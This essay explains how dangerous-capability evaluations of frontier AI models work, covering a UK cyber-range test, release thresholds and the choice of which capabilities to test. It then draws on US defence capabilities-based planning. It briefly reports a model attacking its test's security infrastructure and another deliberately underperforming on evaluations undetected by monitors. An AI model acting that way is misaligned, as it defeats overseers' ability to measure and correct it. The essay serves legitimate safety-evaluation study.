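# Dangerous-capability evaluations of frontier AI models and how to choose which capabilities to test

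## What a dangerous-capability evaluation is and why someone must choose what to test

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of whether, and how well, an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as breaking into a company's network or coaching an amateur through making a pathogen. Evaluators mainly test frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models of their time. One example is OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026. Developers, government institutes and independent groups all run these evaluations, often before a release, and the results inform the developer's decisions about whether to release the model, to whom, and with what protections.

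Developers need to test frontier models because they don't program the models' abilities directly. Training usually starts from a simple objective, predicting the next word or piece of a word across a huge body of text, and broad abilities emerge from that. Dangerous capabilities can therefore arise unexpectedly, and developers can miss them. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) treats this as one of the central difficulties of governing these models. A company that wants to know whether its new model can find security flaws has to test it on some.

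### The working vocabulary

A capability is what a model can do, and a propensity is what it tends to do. A model can be more capable of causing harm than another but less prone to misbehave, as measurements in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) illustrate. GPT-6 Astra was a much more capable hacker than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks in which they could attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the problem. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

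A threat model describes the steps by which an actor could use a capability to cause harm. For example, a novice uses an AI model to fix failed attempts at growing a virus, succeeds where they would otherwise have given up, and releases the virus. From this, an evaluator can see that they need to test whether the AI model helps with laboratory troubleshooting. "AI helps terrorists" is too vague to be a threat model because it doesn't identify a specific capability to test.

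Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the usual study design in its report *Frontier Capability Assessments*. Some biology novices use the model, a control group uses only ordinary online resources, and the evaluator compares the two groups' success. If 20 in 100 novices succeeded without the model and 30 in 100 succeeded with it, the uplift would be ten percentage points.

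Responsible evaluators don't ask novices to make a real pathogen. They give them a proxy task, a safe or cheap task whose result stands in for that of a dangerous or expensive one. In cybersecurity, the standard proxy has been the "capture the flag" puzzle, a toy system with a deliberate flaw. In *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk on Google DeepMind's early test suite, Phuong (2024) noted that people design these puzzles mainly for entertainment and training, and called the link between the suite's tests and its threat models very rough.

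Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability in a test through tools, prompting or further training. Phuong reported that a few weeks of elicitation raised scores by about 30%. A capability threshold is a level of capability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. A typical threshold is the ability to give people with basic technical training significant help in making and using a biological weapon.

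### One evaluation from start to finish

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British government, published the results of a test named Zero Energy. The evaluators began by naming a capability. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), they wanted to learn whether a model can autonomously discover and exploit a way through a company network. Specialists had reviewed the network's security design, and nobody had planted a weakness in it.

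To turn the capability into a concrete task, AISI then simulated the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The network had separate corporate, management and research sections, and its machines ran software to detect attacks. The model had to take administrative control of the research section. As proof, it had to obtain the stored, scrambled form of the chief administrator's password, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

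The model had a computer connected to the network and running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with programs for security testing. It had no internet access, no login credentials, and no instructions beyond the objective. AISI also disabled the safeguards that block hacking in the public versions, because a refusal could have hidden the ability being tested.

Each run was scored only on whether the model reached the objective. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished (an infrastructure fault cut one short), as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

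After the test, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to revisit their risk assessments and to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, added that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling its results "a floor, not a ceiling", and the same is true of most capability tests. A score records the best performance under the prompts, tools, time and money that the evaluators tried. The model's ability is the best performance that anyone could get out of it, which is at least as high and may be higher. A success is therefore strong evidence that a model has a capability, but a failure is only weak evidence that it lacks one. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures establish only that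 it did not get through in those runs, with that budget. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a model may fail a test with today's tools and pass it with later ones. A model may also score low on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, when testers pushed it to, could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the company's monitors detecting it.

A result can overstate a model's ability, though, if the test is easier than its designers believe. A fault in Zero Energy's router let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to be inaccessible at the start. Twelve successes out of twelve therefore set a lower bound on the models' ability to attack from inside the network, but are much weaker evidence of their ability to attack from outside. The result also doesn't establish how much risk the models pose, because the simulated company had no human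 defenders and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

### What a result can decide

An evaluation result can lead a company to delay a product. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks, has a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets this threshold if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human intervention. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

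OpenAI first tested GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, where models build attacks from known flaws, and it scored 100%. The model might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, all disclosed between June and August 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that on an internal test of V8 and Chrome flaws from those same months, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 31.5% of attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra in 53.5%. It is unclear how much of the drop from 100% comes from leaked answers and how much from harder problems. In expert-led assessments, GPT-6 Astra also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and chained them into working attacks.

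OpenAI concluded that the model was its first to meet the Critical threshold. It delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections, and at first it limited advanced cybersecurity use to a small group of testers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the framework required safeguards even for use within the company. Such restrictions can also make a model less useful. OpenAI tightened its default limits again for GPT-6.2, and Infobae reports that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for legitimate security work. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has blocks on high-risk biology and cybersecurity tasks, while Claude Mythos 5 is available without those blocks to a small number of trusted partners.

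A dangerous-capability evaluation starts only after someone has decided that a capability is worth testing. The tracked categories in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Other companies and some laws have their own lists. Thresholds exist only for capabilities that are on a list.

### The nine capabilities of 2023

In May 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gave the first broad statement of the idea. Its 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and several universities and research institutes. Individual tests already existed. Before GPT-4 and Claude were released more widely, ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, had checked whether the models could spread and sustain themselves. The paper added a general scheme, with a definition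 of the harms that matter and a list of capabilities to look for.

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" defines extreme harm as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of economic or environmental damage, or comparable disruption to the social and political order, such as a war between states. It proposes dangerous-capability evaluations to measure whether a model could cause such harm, and alignment evaluations to measure whether it has the propensity to. Its rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it acts against its developers' intentions. Under that rule, good behaviour does not excuse a dangerous capability, though it does form part of the case for releasing the model anyway. The paper predicts that alignment evaluations will be harder to build. That seems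 right, because they have to show that a model behaves well in every setting it might encounter, whereas a single success is enough to prove an ability.

Their list has nine entries:

| Capability | What the model could do |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Find and exploit flaws in computer systems, and evade detection once inside |
| Deception | Build and maintain believable falsehoods; pass as a human |
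| Persuasion and manipulation | Shift people's beliefs, or get them to do things they otherwise would not |
| Political strategy | Plan how an actor could gain and use political influence |
| Weapons acquisition | Gain access to existing weapons, or help to build new ones |
| Long-horizon planning | Make and adapt plans with many dependent steps, including in unfamiliar settings |
| AI development | Build new AI systems, or adapt existing ones for dangerous tasks |
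| Situational awareness | Tell whether it is in training, under test or in real use |
| Self-proliferation | Escape its environment, earn money and run copies of itself or other AI systems |

The capabilities on the list are dangerous for different reasons. Weapons acquisition could lead directly to catastrophe. Every developer wants long-horizon planning, which becomes dangerous only when combined with something else. Situational awareness is included because it would help a misaligned model get around human oversight. Even this first list involved choosing what to leave out. Shevlane and colleagues omitted many generally useful abilities, such as browsing the internet and understanding text, though they granted that these might matter too.

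They also set aside two classes of risk. The first is structural risk, which depends especially heavily on how AI interacts with larger social, political and economic forces, such as an arms race between states that fear each other's AI. Tests of a single model shed less light on these risks. The second is incompetence, where a model does an important job badly, such as misreading a medical scan. They thought existing tests of accuracy and robustness suited that problem better. Both exclusions are reasonable, but a model could pass every evaluation in this tradition and still do a great deal of damage.

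### The selection problem

Shevlane and colleagues wanted a set of evaluations to cover as many plausible threat models as possible. They described their nine capabilities as a non-exhaustive list and did not rank them. Evaluators never have room to test everything, and the list doesn't help them decide what to drop.

Evaluators must choose what to test partly because capabilities can combine. "Model evaluation for extreme risks" lists nine dangerous capabilities and predicts that the riskiest scenarios will involve several at once. Nine capabilities form 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 pairs and 9 × 8 × 7 / 6 = 84 triples, which makes 129 things to test when the nine are also tested on their own. Testing each with three kinds of actor (a novice, a skilled criminal group and a model acting by itself) brings the total to 387. Testing with and without internet access, which can change the result considerably,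 doubles that to 774. At one week per test, a single team would need almost 15 years.

The figure is only an illustration, too high in some respects and too low in others. Many of the combinations are pointless, and one good test can exercise several capabilities together. Zero Energy, for example, called for both cyber-offence and hours of planning. But each entry covers several separate skills (such as finding a flaw, exploiting it and avoiding detection), and a human accomplice or a second model can supply one the model lacks. The Frontier Model Forum warns that testing one model at a time may miss two models with complementary strengths. An evaluator can strike most of the 774 off the list, but must first make the difficult judgement of which ones matter.

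Expert time is the main limit on testing. The Zero Energy test took five months to design, build and secure, whereas a median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra on it cost $168 in computing. A model solved the test the first time AISI used it. The time and effort required vary widely with the type of test. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers can complete comparisons on mostly automated benchmarks within days. Tests of a bottleneck, the step that most limits whether a path to harm succeeds, take from a few days to a couple of weeks when a model is near a threshold. Simulations of large parts of an attack, often with human participants, are so demanding that developers may not be able to run them for every model.

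Time is also short. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates of one outside assessment, which covered only biology. The group received access to the model on 26 October, got updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model four days later.

More money and time would allow more tests but not a complete set, because nobody has thought of some of the paths to harm. Shevlane and colleagues counted unknown threat models among the basic limits of evaluation, and expected the problem to grow as models became able to find their own creative routes to harm. Evaluators therefore have to divide a small budget among dangers that they cannot fully list and whose probabilities they cannot agree on. Defence ministries have long bought equipment and trained forces under similar conditions. Some of them use capabilities-based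 planning, which looks for abilities that would be useful in many possible conflicts instead of preparing for a single predicted one.

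## How defence planners prepare without predicting the next war

Governments buy military equipment years before they know whom they will fight, and forecasts are little help. In *Challenges in Using Scenario Planning for Defense Strategy*, Fitzsimmons (2018) reports that Lawrence Freedman and Colin Gray, two of the best-known scholars of military strategy, each wrote a book on aspects of the problem and concluded that people who predict the future of war are usually wrong.

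Capabilities-based planning is a way to prepare for war without predicting which war will come. In *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (2002), Paul K. Davis gave a definition of it that many American planners adopted, and a procedure for carrying it out. Davis, a former Defense Department official working at the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research institute, wrote for the staff of the US Secretary of Defense. He thought the basic idea was old and that the department's way of analysing its needs had drifted away from it.

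### Planning against one big enemy

For nearly four decades, starting under Secretary Robert McNamara in the 1960s, the US Defense Department planned its forces around bounding threats, enemies so demanding that a force able to defeat them should also be able to handle lesser ones. Planners turned each threat into one or two point scenarios. A point scenario is a single, fully specified course of events that planners treat as if it were the requirement. It fixes the enemy, the warning time, the units on each side, and the days when American forces start to deploy and the fighting starts.

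Davis calls this a trick that served reasonably well for many years. Secretaries of defense knew they would end up using the forces in ways that looked nothing like the scenario. The trick worked because the Soviet Union challenged the United States worldwide, on land, at sea, in the air and in space, so a force built to fight it needed some of almost everything. That made the force versatile, even though planners had tested it against very few wars.

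The US Department of Defense kept its planning method after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. In 1993 Secretary Les Aspin replaced the Soviet threat with a requirement to fight two regional wars, which in practice meant wars against Iraq and North Korea. In 1990 General Colin Powell had suggested generic eastern and western wars, but Aspin found such scenarios too abstract. Aspin's review cautioned against treating the two wars as a new bounding threat, but the department soon treated them as one. During the 1990s planners made the scenarios harder by giving Iraq and North Korea larger armies than either seemed likely to have.

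The two planning scenarios, invasions by the conventional armies of Iraq and North Korea, posed a much narrower range of challenges than the Soviet threat had. A force could do well in both and still be badly prepared to stop killings by scattered irregular fighters, as in Kosovo, or to destroy a terrorist group's mountain stronghold. Davis agreed that the United States needed a large force, but he argued that Iraq and North Korea were not the main reason and that planning for them gave little guidance on what units the force should contain.

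Enlarging the enemy's army did not solve the problem either. People often called the department's scenarios worst cases, which Davis found very ironic, because they were harsh in some respects and very optimistic in others. An enemy gives plenty of warning while it assembles a huge army, and wars in familiar places came with well-stocked bases already in position. A smaller army that attacked suddenly, somewhere without prepared bases, might be harder to stop. Any single scenario has this defect, because the features that make it harder in one way tend to make it easier in another.

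### The definition and the 2001 review

Davis defines capabilities-based planning as planning under uncertainty to provide capabilities suited to "a wide range" of challenges and conditions, within a budget that forces planners to choose.

He puts uncertainty at the front of the definition because he regards it as fundamental. Planners may not know whether they will have an hour's warning of an attack or a week's. His 2012 RAND retrospective on planning under uncertainty uses the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where people do not know with confidence which model describes the problem, what the probabilities are, or how to value the outcomes. A planner in that position cannot simply calculate the most likely war and prepare for it.

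The words "wide range" in the definition distinguish a capability from a solution to one problem. Davis compares planners to a couple designing a house who ask for plenty of electrical sockets because they don't know what equipment they will own in twenty years. An aircraft designer knows even less about where customers will fly, so works with a performance envelope, the range of conditions in which the aircraft must function, instead of a single route. Imagining specific uses still helps to set the envelope. For example, a helicopter designer who has thought about deserts is more likely to allow for dust that wears away the rotor blades.

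Planners have a fixed budget, so they cannot buy everything that might be useful and have to say which challenges they will meet less well.

The *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* (2001), one of the US Department of Defense's four-yearly strategy reviews, made the idea official policy. The department wrote that the United States "cannot know with confidence" which nation, combination of nations or non-state group would threaten it decades later, but that it could anticipate the capabilities an adversary might use. Planning would therefore focus more on "how an adversary might fight" than on who the adversary might be or where the war might take place. In the foreword, the department said that it had largely completed the review before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that the attacks confirmed the need for such a strategy.

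The department presented the change as a move from a "threat-based" model to a "capabilities-based" one, and GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, described it the same way in 2002. Davis calls that contrast a red herring. He points out that nobody seriously proposes to spend nearly $400 billion a year on general insurance against the abstract possibility of a threat arising somewhere. Capabilities-based planners worry about threats a great deal, but they reject dependence on one or a few point scenarios. The National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) also blamed the earlier method's failings more on its point scenarios than on its use of threats.

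Planners need scenarios because people find problems and think of solutions more readily when they have a concrete situation in front of them, preferably a real or realistic one. An organisation goes wrong when it forgets that the scenario was an illustration and begins to optimise for it.

### From a list of wars to a list of missions

The procedure begins with a list of possible wars, each described by little more than a name. Davis gives 15 examples that US forces sent abroad might face. Some are specific, such as China attacking Taiwan or Russia invading the Baltic states. Others are generic, such as an intervention in the "next Kosovo" or an attack on a rogue state's underground weapons sites. Generic entries have the diplomatic advantage of not presenting a particular country as an enemy. Davis expects the list to do little more than broaden people's imagination, since a name leaves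 out most of what would determine a war's result.

Planners then open each named scenario into a space of cases. They imagine that they are setting up a war game and ask what they would have to specify before they could run it. Davis sorts the answers into six groups:

| Group of variables | What can vary |
|---|---|
| Political and military context | How the war began, who is allied with whom, how much warning there was |
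| Objectives and strategies | What each side wants, and whether the enemy threatens neighbours that offer bases to US forces |
| Forces | Their size, type and nominal capabilities |
| Force effectiveness | Training, morale and cohesion |
| Environment | Terrain and weather |
| Other model assumptions | How fast armies move, and how well weapons work in the confusion of battle |

The criteria for success can act as a seventh group. Halting an invasion early is a different task from halting it eventually, and defeating an army is different from pursuing it deep into its own country.

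If each of the six groups had only three settings, a single named scenario would contain 3⁶ = 729 cases, and the 15 scenarios together would contain 10,935. In practice each group contains many variables, and Davis expects serious studies to involve thousands or even millions of cases. Analysts had usually coped by holding most of the factors constant, which in effect returned them to point scenarios.

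Davis's alternative is exploratory analysis. Analysts build a simple model with perhaps a dozen variables, vary them together instead of one at a time, and look for the combinations that lead to success or failure. The model has to be simple because nobody can explore every combination of inputs in a detailed one. But a simple model can leave out something crucial, so Davis wants analysts to use it alongside detailed simulations, human war games and evidence from the field.

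This exploration tends to change people's ideas about what they need. They often find that the specific war they plan for matters less than assumptions buried in the database, and that the total size of the force matters less than the part that can act in the first days. Good command and control matters in every region. Because the same needs recur in many wars, planners can replace the long list of wars with a short list of missions, which Davis calls operational challenges. He proposes seven, including halting an invading army immediately, destroying vehicles that carry missiles with mass-casualty weapons, stopping the killing in a small conflict, and destroying terrorist strongholds.

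The list can be short because most capabilities will "come along naturally", in Davis's phrase. The Air Force will pursue air superiority whether or not the Secretary of Defense tells it to, so listing it would waste the secretary's time. The list should contain missions that are both hard and likely to suffer without the secretary's attention. This is a sensible use of a senior official's time, but it relies on someone checking that the capabilities expected to develop naturally actually do.

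Each entry describes something a commander might have to accomplish. More aircraft or communications bandwidth does not qualify, because these are inputs, and a force can have plenty of both and still fail. The entries also specify circumstances, especially speed. Several contain words such as "immediate" or "early", because the same operation might be fairly easy for a force with months to prepare.

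### Stopping an invasion within 100 kilometres

Davis analyses the mission of halting an invading army. His illustrative goal is to stop it within 100 km, a distance consistent with the depth of Kuwait. An army that meets little opposition on the ground can advance 40 to 100 km a day, so it would cover that distance in one to two and a half days. Reinforcements that need a week to reach the area would arrive too late to help meet the goal.

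Planners next divide the mission into critical components, the parts without which the whole mission fails. Here, the defenders must set up command and intelligence, deploy forces and supplies, suppress or avoid the enemy's air defences, and attack the moving army. Because the invader needs so little time, all four components must work from essentially the first day of the war, unless the defenders can slow the advance, for example by bombing the roads at narrow points.

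The components describe purposes and leave the means open. Defenders can "suppress or avoid" air defences by bombing them, flying stealth aircraft, or firing missiles from beyond their range. If planners had required a certain number of weapons for attacking radars, they would have ruled out the other solutions before comparing them. Davis says this kind of overspecification had been a classic problem in earlier attempts to manage the department by numerical targets.

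To learn what would meet the goal, he and his colleagues modelled an attempt to stop the army using only aircraft and missiles. They used five main variables: the army's speed, the number of armoured vehicles that the defenders must destroy before it halts, the delay before they can attack because of air defences, the number of aircraft available at the start, and the number of vehicles that each one destroys per day. A simplified version of the calculation is:

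distance = speed × (delay + vehicles to destroy ÷ (aircraft × vehicles destroyed per aircraft per day))

Suppose that the army moves at 35 km a day and halts after losing 1,000 vehicles, that air defences delay the attack by one day, and that 100 aircraft each destroy four vehicles a day. The aircraft need two and a half days to destroy 1,000 vehicles. With the first day's delay, the army advances for three and a half days and covers about 123 km. The full model also includes reinforcements arriving daily, which bring the distance down to roughly the 100 km goal. The simplified formula shows how the result changes with the assumptions:

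| Army's speed | Delay from air defences | Aircraft at the start | Distance before the army halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 km a day | 1 day | 100 | 123 km |
| 35 km a day | 1 day | 200 | 79 km |
| 35 km a day | 5 days | 100 | 263 km |
| 35 km a day | 5 days | 200 | 219 km |
| 70 km a day | 1 day | 100 | 245 km |

With a five-day delay, the army covers 175 km before the first aircraft can attack it, so no number of extra aircraft can meet the goal. Doubling the fleet shortens the advance by only 44 km, while cutting the delay to one day shortens it by 140 km with the original fleet. A planner who looked only at the size of the air force would miss this and might spend money on more aircraft instead of on reducing the delay.

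The calculation also shows how planners can prepare for an enemy without naming it. Defenders might need to destroy 1,000 vehicles to stop either a poorly motivated army of five divisions that gives up after losing 20% of its vehicles or a determined army of two divisions that fights until it has lost half. The two armies pose the same problem if they move at the same speed. However, the underlying study concerned the deserts around the Persian Gulf, and Davis notes that the relevant variables would change somewhat for Korea.

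Planners can then define measures of progress. One is how long a joint headquarters takes, after a usable warning, to gain effective control of forces from the different services. Earlier work had suggested that the main obstacles to doing this quickly were organisation and practice, so the 2001 review ordered the creation of standing joint headquarters, which would already exist when a crisis began.

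### Choosing what to buy

An option's performance in the standard scenario can be a poor guide to its value. Davis illustrates this with a proposed joint force that could deploy very quickly. The standard scenario assumed that American forces would start deploying well before a war, in which case existing forces were likely to succeed. If they started only when the war did, they would probably fail even against fairly small enemies. The new force would make success possible in many of these late-starting cases if other things went well, such as having competent allies on the spot. The United States could therefore win a wider range of wars, but planners would hardly notice this benefit if they tested the new force only in a scenario where existing forces already did well.

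Large organisations cannot explore thousands of cases every time they compare two purchases. RAND's retrospective describes a later shortcut, in which analysts explore the full space once and then choose a small "spanning set" of test scenarios. Each scenario stresses a different kind of difficulty, so a force that passes them all will probably cope with the cases in between. A study of rapid long-range strikes with conventional weapons produced three kinds of test, for the speed of the response, the intelligence needed to find moving targets, and the ability to destroy hardened underground sites. The department ends up with a few standard scenarios again, but it now has reason to believe that they represent the full range of cases.

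Planners must also decide how much of each capability to buy. Davis bases this on cost and on the circumstances in which a larger capability would be useful. For example, the United States keeps the ability to drop a brigade by parachute but not a division, because the larger capability would be expensive and planners had trouble thinking of situations that called for it. Davis rejects spending in proportion to each war's probability multiplied by the damage it would do. Some wars are improbable because the United States is prepared for them, and they could become more likely if it cut the relevant forces.

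He suggests a scorecard for choosing between different kinds of spending. Planners rate each option from 0 to 10 on how it would affect each of two classes of conflict, the management of the armed forces, and the combined goal of reassuring allies and deterring enemies, then add up the weighted ratings. In his example, which uses invented figures, a package of small precision bombs is rated 7, 5, 5 and 7, with weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/4 and 1/4. Its total is about 6.2, compared with 5 for the existing force.

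Davis divides each option's total score by its cost. The table below divides only the improvement over the existing force by that cost, which better measures what the extra money buys. Both methods give the same ranking.

| Option | Total score | Extra cost | Improvement per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small precision bombs | 6.2 | $50 million | 23 |
| Standing joint headquarters | 6.8 | $250 million | 7.0 |
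| Support for independent brigades | 7.1 | $300 million | 6.9 |
| Extra squadron of F-22 fighters | 6.2 | $600 million | 1.9 |
| Smaller intelligence and communications package | 6.4 | $1 billion | 1.4 |
| Larger intelligence and communications package | 7.0 | $2 billion | 1.0 |

The bombs and the fighters have the same total score, but the fighters cost 12 times as much. The larger intelligence package has nearly the highest score but ranks last. These rankings apply only to the next purchase. If the United States had no F-22s, its first squadrons might be worth far more than the extra one in this table.

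The weights are matters of judgement, so Davis recommends repeating the exercise from about three respectable points of view. One person might care most about being ready for a war now, while another might worry more about a major war in the future. Some options will rank highly from every point of view, which makes it "embarrassing" not to fund them. In his experience these are often mundane things that no single service champions, such as spare parts for transport aircraft. Where the rankings differ, the scorecard only makes the disagreement clearer, and leaders still have to decide.

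### Evidence from earlier cases

Davis gives several historical cases of planners working this way, whatever they called it. Military transport planners, for example, had always assumed that their ships and aircraft would go wherever the next crisis was. They set goals for the amount of cargo the fleet could move over a given distance each day, and used scenarios mainly to judge how much was enough.

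His most striking case is the Persian Gulf, where the United States had almost no ability to fight in the late 1970s. A 1979 Pentagon study, on which he was lead author, led to ships loaded in advance with equipment for Marine brigades, faster sea transport, and a rapid-deployment headquarters that later became US Central Command. The planners stressed from the start that the brigades could be used anywhere in the world. Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, and in 1991 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney noted that the capabilities used in the Gulf War went back to decisions made a decade earlier.

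The case is not conclusive, because the planners' illustrative scenario in 1979 was an Iraqi invasion of Kuwait. They had in effect predicted the war, and a planner who believed in that one scenario might have bought much the same equipment. The intervening years are better evidence for the method. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the department switched to planning for the defence of Iran and concentrated on that for years, yet the forces it built were still useful against Iraq. However, an advocate of the method chose these examples, and one of them is his own work. They show that planning for general capabilities can succeed, but not how often it does or whether it beats the alternatives.

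### Objections and later use

Critics have objected that if planners cannot say which wars are likely, the supporters of almost any weapon can describe a future in which it would be vital, and nobody has grounds to refuse them. Davis answers with the economic part of his definition, under which a weapon has to compete with other uses of the same money. A weapon that is valuable only in rare circumstances will do badly on a scorecard that covers many. This is a good answer in principle, but it works only if leaders make the comparison. RAND's retrospective concedes that in the early years the department often did not get around to making the choices needed to stay within its budget.

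A second complaint, which Kendall made in 2002, is that the method provides tools for a possible future conflict but is of little use in deciding how large the force should be or what shape it should take. The two-war standard did at least yield a number, since analysts could estimate what it would take to fight Iraq and North Korea at the same time. Davis largely accepts the point about size. He writes that the question of how much is enough has no general or rigorous solution, and offers portfolio comparisons and judgement instead. He can fairly reply that the old number was precise only because planners had fixed so many assumptions in advance. His method is more useful for deciding the force's shape. As the invasion example shows, planners can use it to find that shortening a delay is worth more than adding aircraft.

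The method also makes accounting difficult. A drone that can both watch and strike contributes to several missions, and planners have no obvious rule for dividing its cost among them. The word "capability" is also ambiguous. It can mean a result (destroying a radar), the task that produces the result (flying the strike) or the unit that does the task (a squadron). The Pentagon agreed on an official definition in 2004, but made it broad enough to cover all three, so people could still misunderstand one another.

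Some early implementers made the mistake Davis had warned about. According to RAND's retrospective, they refused to discuss scenarios with specific adversaries because they had heard that the new approach replaced threat-based planning. It adds that the term acquired some "baggage" as a result, although the department accepted the basic concept and later applied it better.

The approach spread nonetheless. Davis reports in *Capabilities-based planning* (2008) that the US Department of Homeland Security and other federal, state and national organisations had adopted or borrowed from it. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) spent the first half of 2006 laying the groundwork for a formal Pentagon instruction on how to apply the approach. IDA has also spent more than two decades helping foreign governments improve their force planning, in some cases by introducing a version of the method.

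The underlying analysis proved harder to change than the vocabulary. In 2002 Davis asked for simple models that analysts could use to explore many cases, and in *Capabilities for Joint Analysis in the Department of Defense* (2016) was still urging the Pentagon to put more emphasis on simple models and human war games. The department built a formal process, Support for Strategic Analysis, to produce shared scenarios. In *Scenario Planning and Strategy in the Pentagon*, Fitzsimmons (2019) found that this process influenced top-level strategy less than its designers intended, and that scenario analysis was most effective when it supported decisions about which capabilities and programmes to develop.

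## Why test capabilities instead of predicting misuses

Evaluators of AI models share the defence planners' problem. Their usual answer is to test what a model can do instead of guessing what people will do with it. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Nobody can list the misuses of a general-purpose model in advance.
2. Many misuses draw on a few shared capabilities.
3. Evaluators can measure a capability before a model's release, but they cannot measure a future user's intent.
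4. Developers can tie safeguards to capabilities.

If all four hold, a fairly small set of tests can guard against many misuses, including some that nobody has imagined. All four hold to a degree, but the exceptions affect what evaluators should test and what they can conclude.

### One capability, many misuses

People can use a general-purpose model for almost anything they can express in words or code. Shevlane and colleagues point out that users may find new applications and new ways of prompting after release. They contrast testing models with regulating particular uses, such as the "high-risk" applications listed in the draft EU AI Act. A regulator relying only on such a list could miss a homework assistant that can also break into banks' computer systems.

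Progress on a known capability is easier to foresee than a criminal's plans, although nobody can list every capability in advance. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* describes a forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering. In early 2025, when the best models scored roughly 60%, researchers extended the trend and predicted 87% by early 2026. Leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Anthropic soon reported 93% for Claude Mythos Preview. Such forecasts can also fail badly, as AISI's did with Zero Energy.

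Different kinds of misuse can rely on the same capability, such as vulnerability discovery, the ability to find exploitable flaws in software. Suppose a model finds an unknown flaw in a program that employees use to log in from home. An extortionist could use the flaw to enter a hospital's network, scramble the patient records and demand payment. A spy could use it to quietly copy a ministry's documents for years, and a saboteur could use it to shut down a water company's pumps. An evaluator can learn something about all three crimes by testing whether the model finds such flaws, without having to predict each crime, its motive and its victim.

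A general-purpose model can have dangerous hacking capabilities. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, Mythos found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. Ben Buchanan, who has worked on AI and cybersecurity for more than a decade, stresses in ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* that Mythos is a general-purpose model. An evaluator would have learned little about the danger from its intended uses.

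Many misuses can share a capability that does not limit any of them. Extortionists, spies and propagandists all need to write convincing messages, but most of them can already do so, and so can every current model, so evaluators would learn almost nothing from testing it. They need to find capabilities that many attackers need but most don't have.

The capabilities worth testing can change. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for breaking its rules on cyber misuse, and concluded that high-risk actors no longer differ from low-risk ones in technical skill, but in how well they coordinate an operation. An evaluator who tested only the ability to find software flaws would miss this. The finding supports testing coordination, but it came from studying real misuse, so evaluators can't choose capabilities well if they ignore what attackers do.

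### Two meanings of "capabilities-based"

Defence analysts talk about capabilities in two senses. One is judging an opponent by what it can do instead of what it seems to want. The other is building one's own forces to suit many possible wars, the method Davis described.

Judging opponents by their capabilities is an older practice. Kehm explains in *Notes on Some Aspects of Intelligence Estimates*, a CIA article from the mid-1950s, that armies had once expected intelligence officers to estimate the enemy's mission and deduce its next moves. After the First World War, the US Army decided that this involved too much clairvoyance. An instructor at its staff college illustrated the problem with a German commander who had changed his mind four times in one day and issued three different orders. In *Notes on 'Capabilities' in National Intelligence*, another CIA article of the period, Smith distinguished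 between describing what a nation can do and predicting what it will do, which he wrote rests partly on "divination, and luck".

In 1958 the political scientist J. David Singer combined capability and intent in a formula, which Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, identifies as the apparent source of a rule that defence analysts still use:

threat perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

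Singer multiplied capability by intent, so the perceived threat falls to zero if either of them does. He was writing about disarmament and proposed reducing capability by handing weapons over to the United Nations. Greenhough notes that the Cold War threat ended instead when the Soviet Union collapsed and the intent disappeared.

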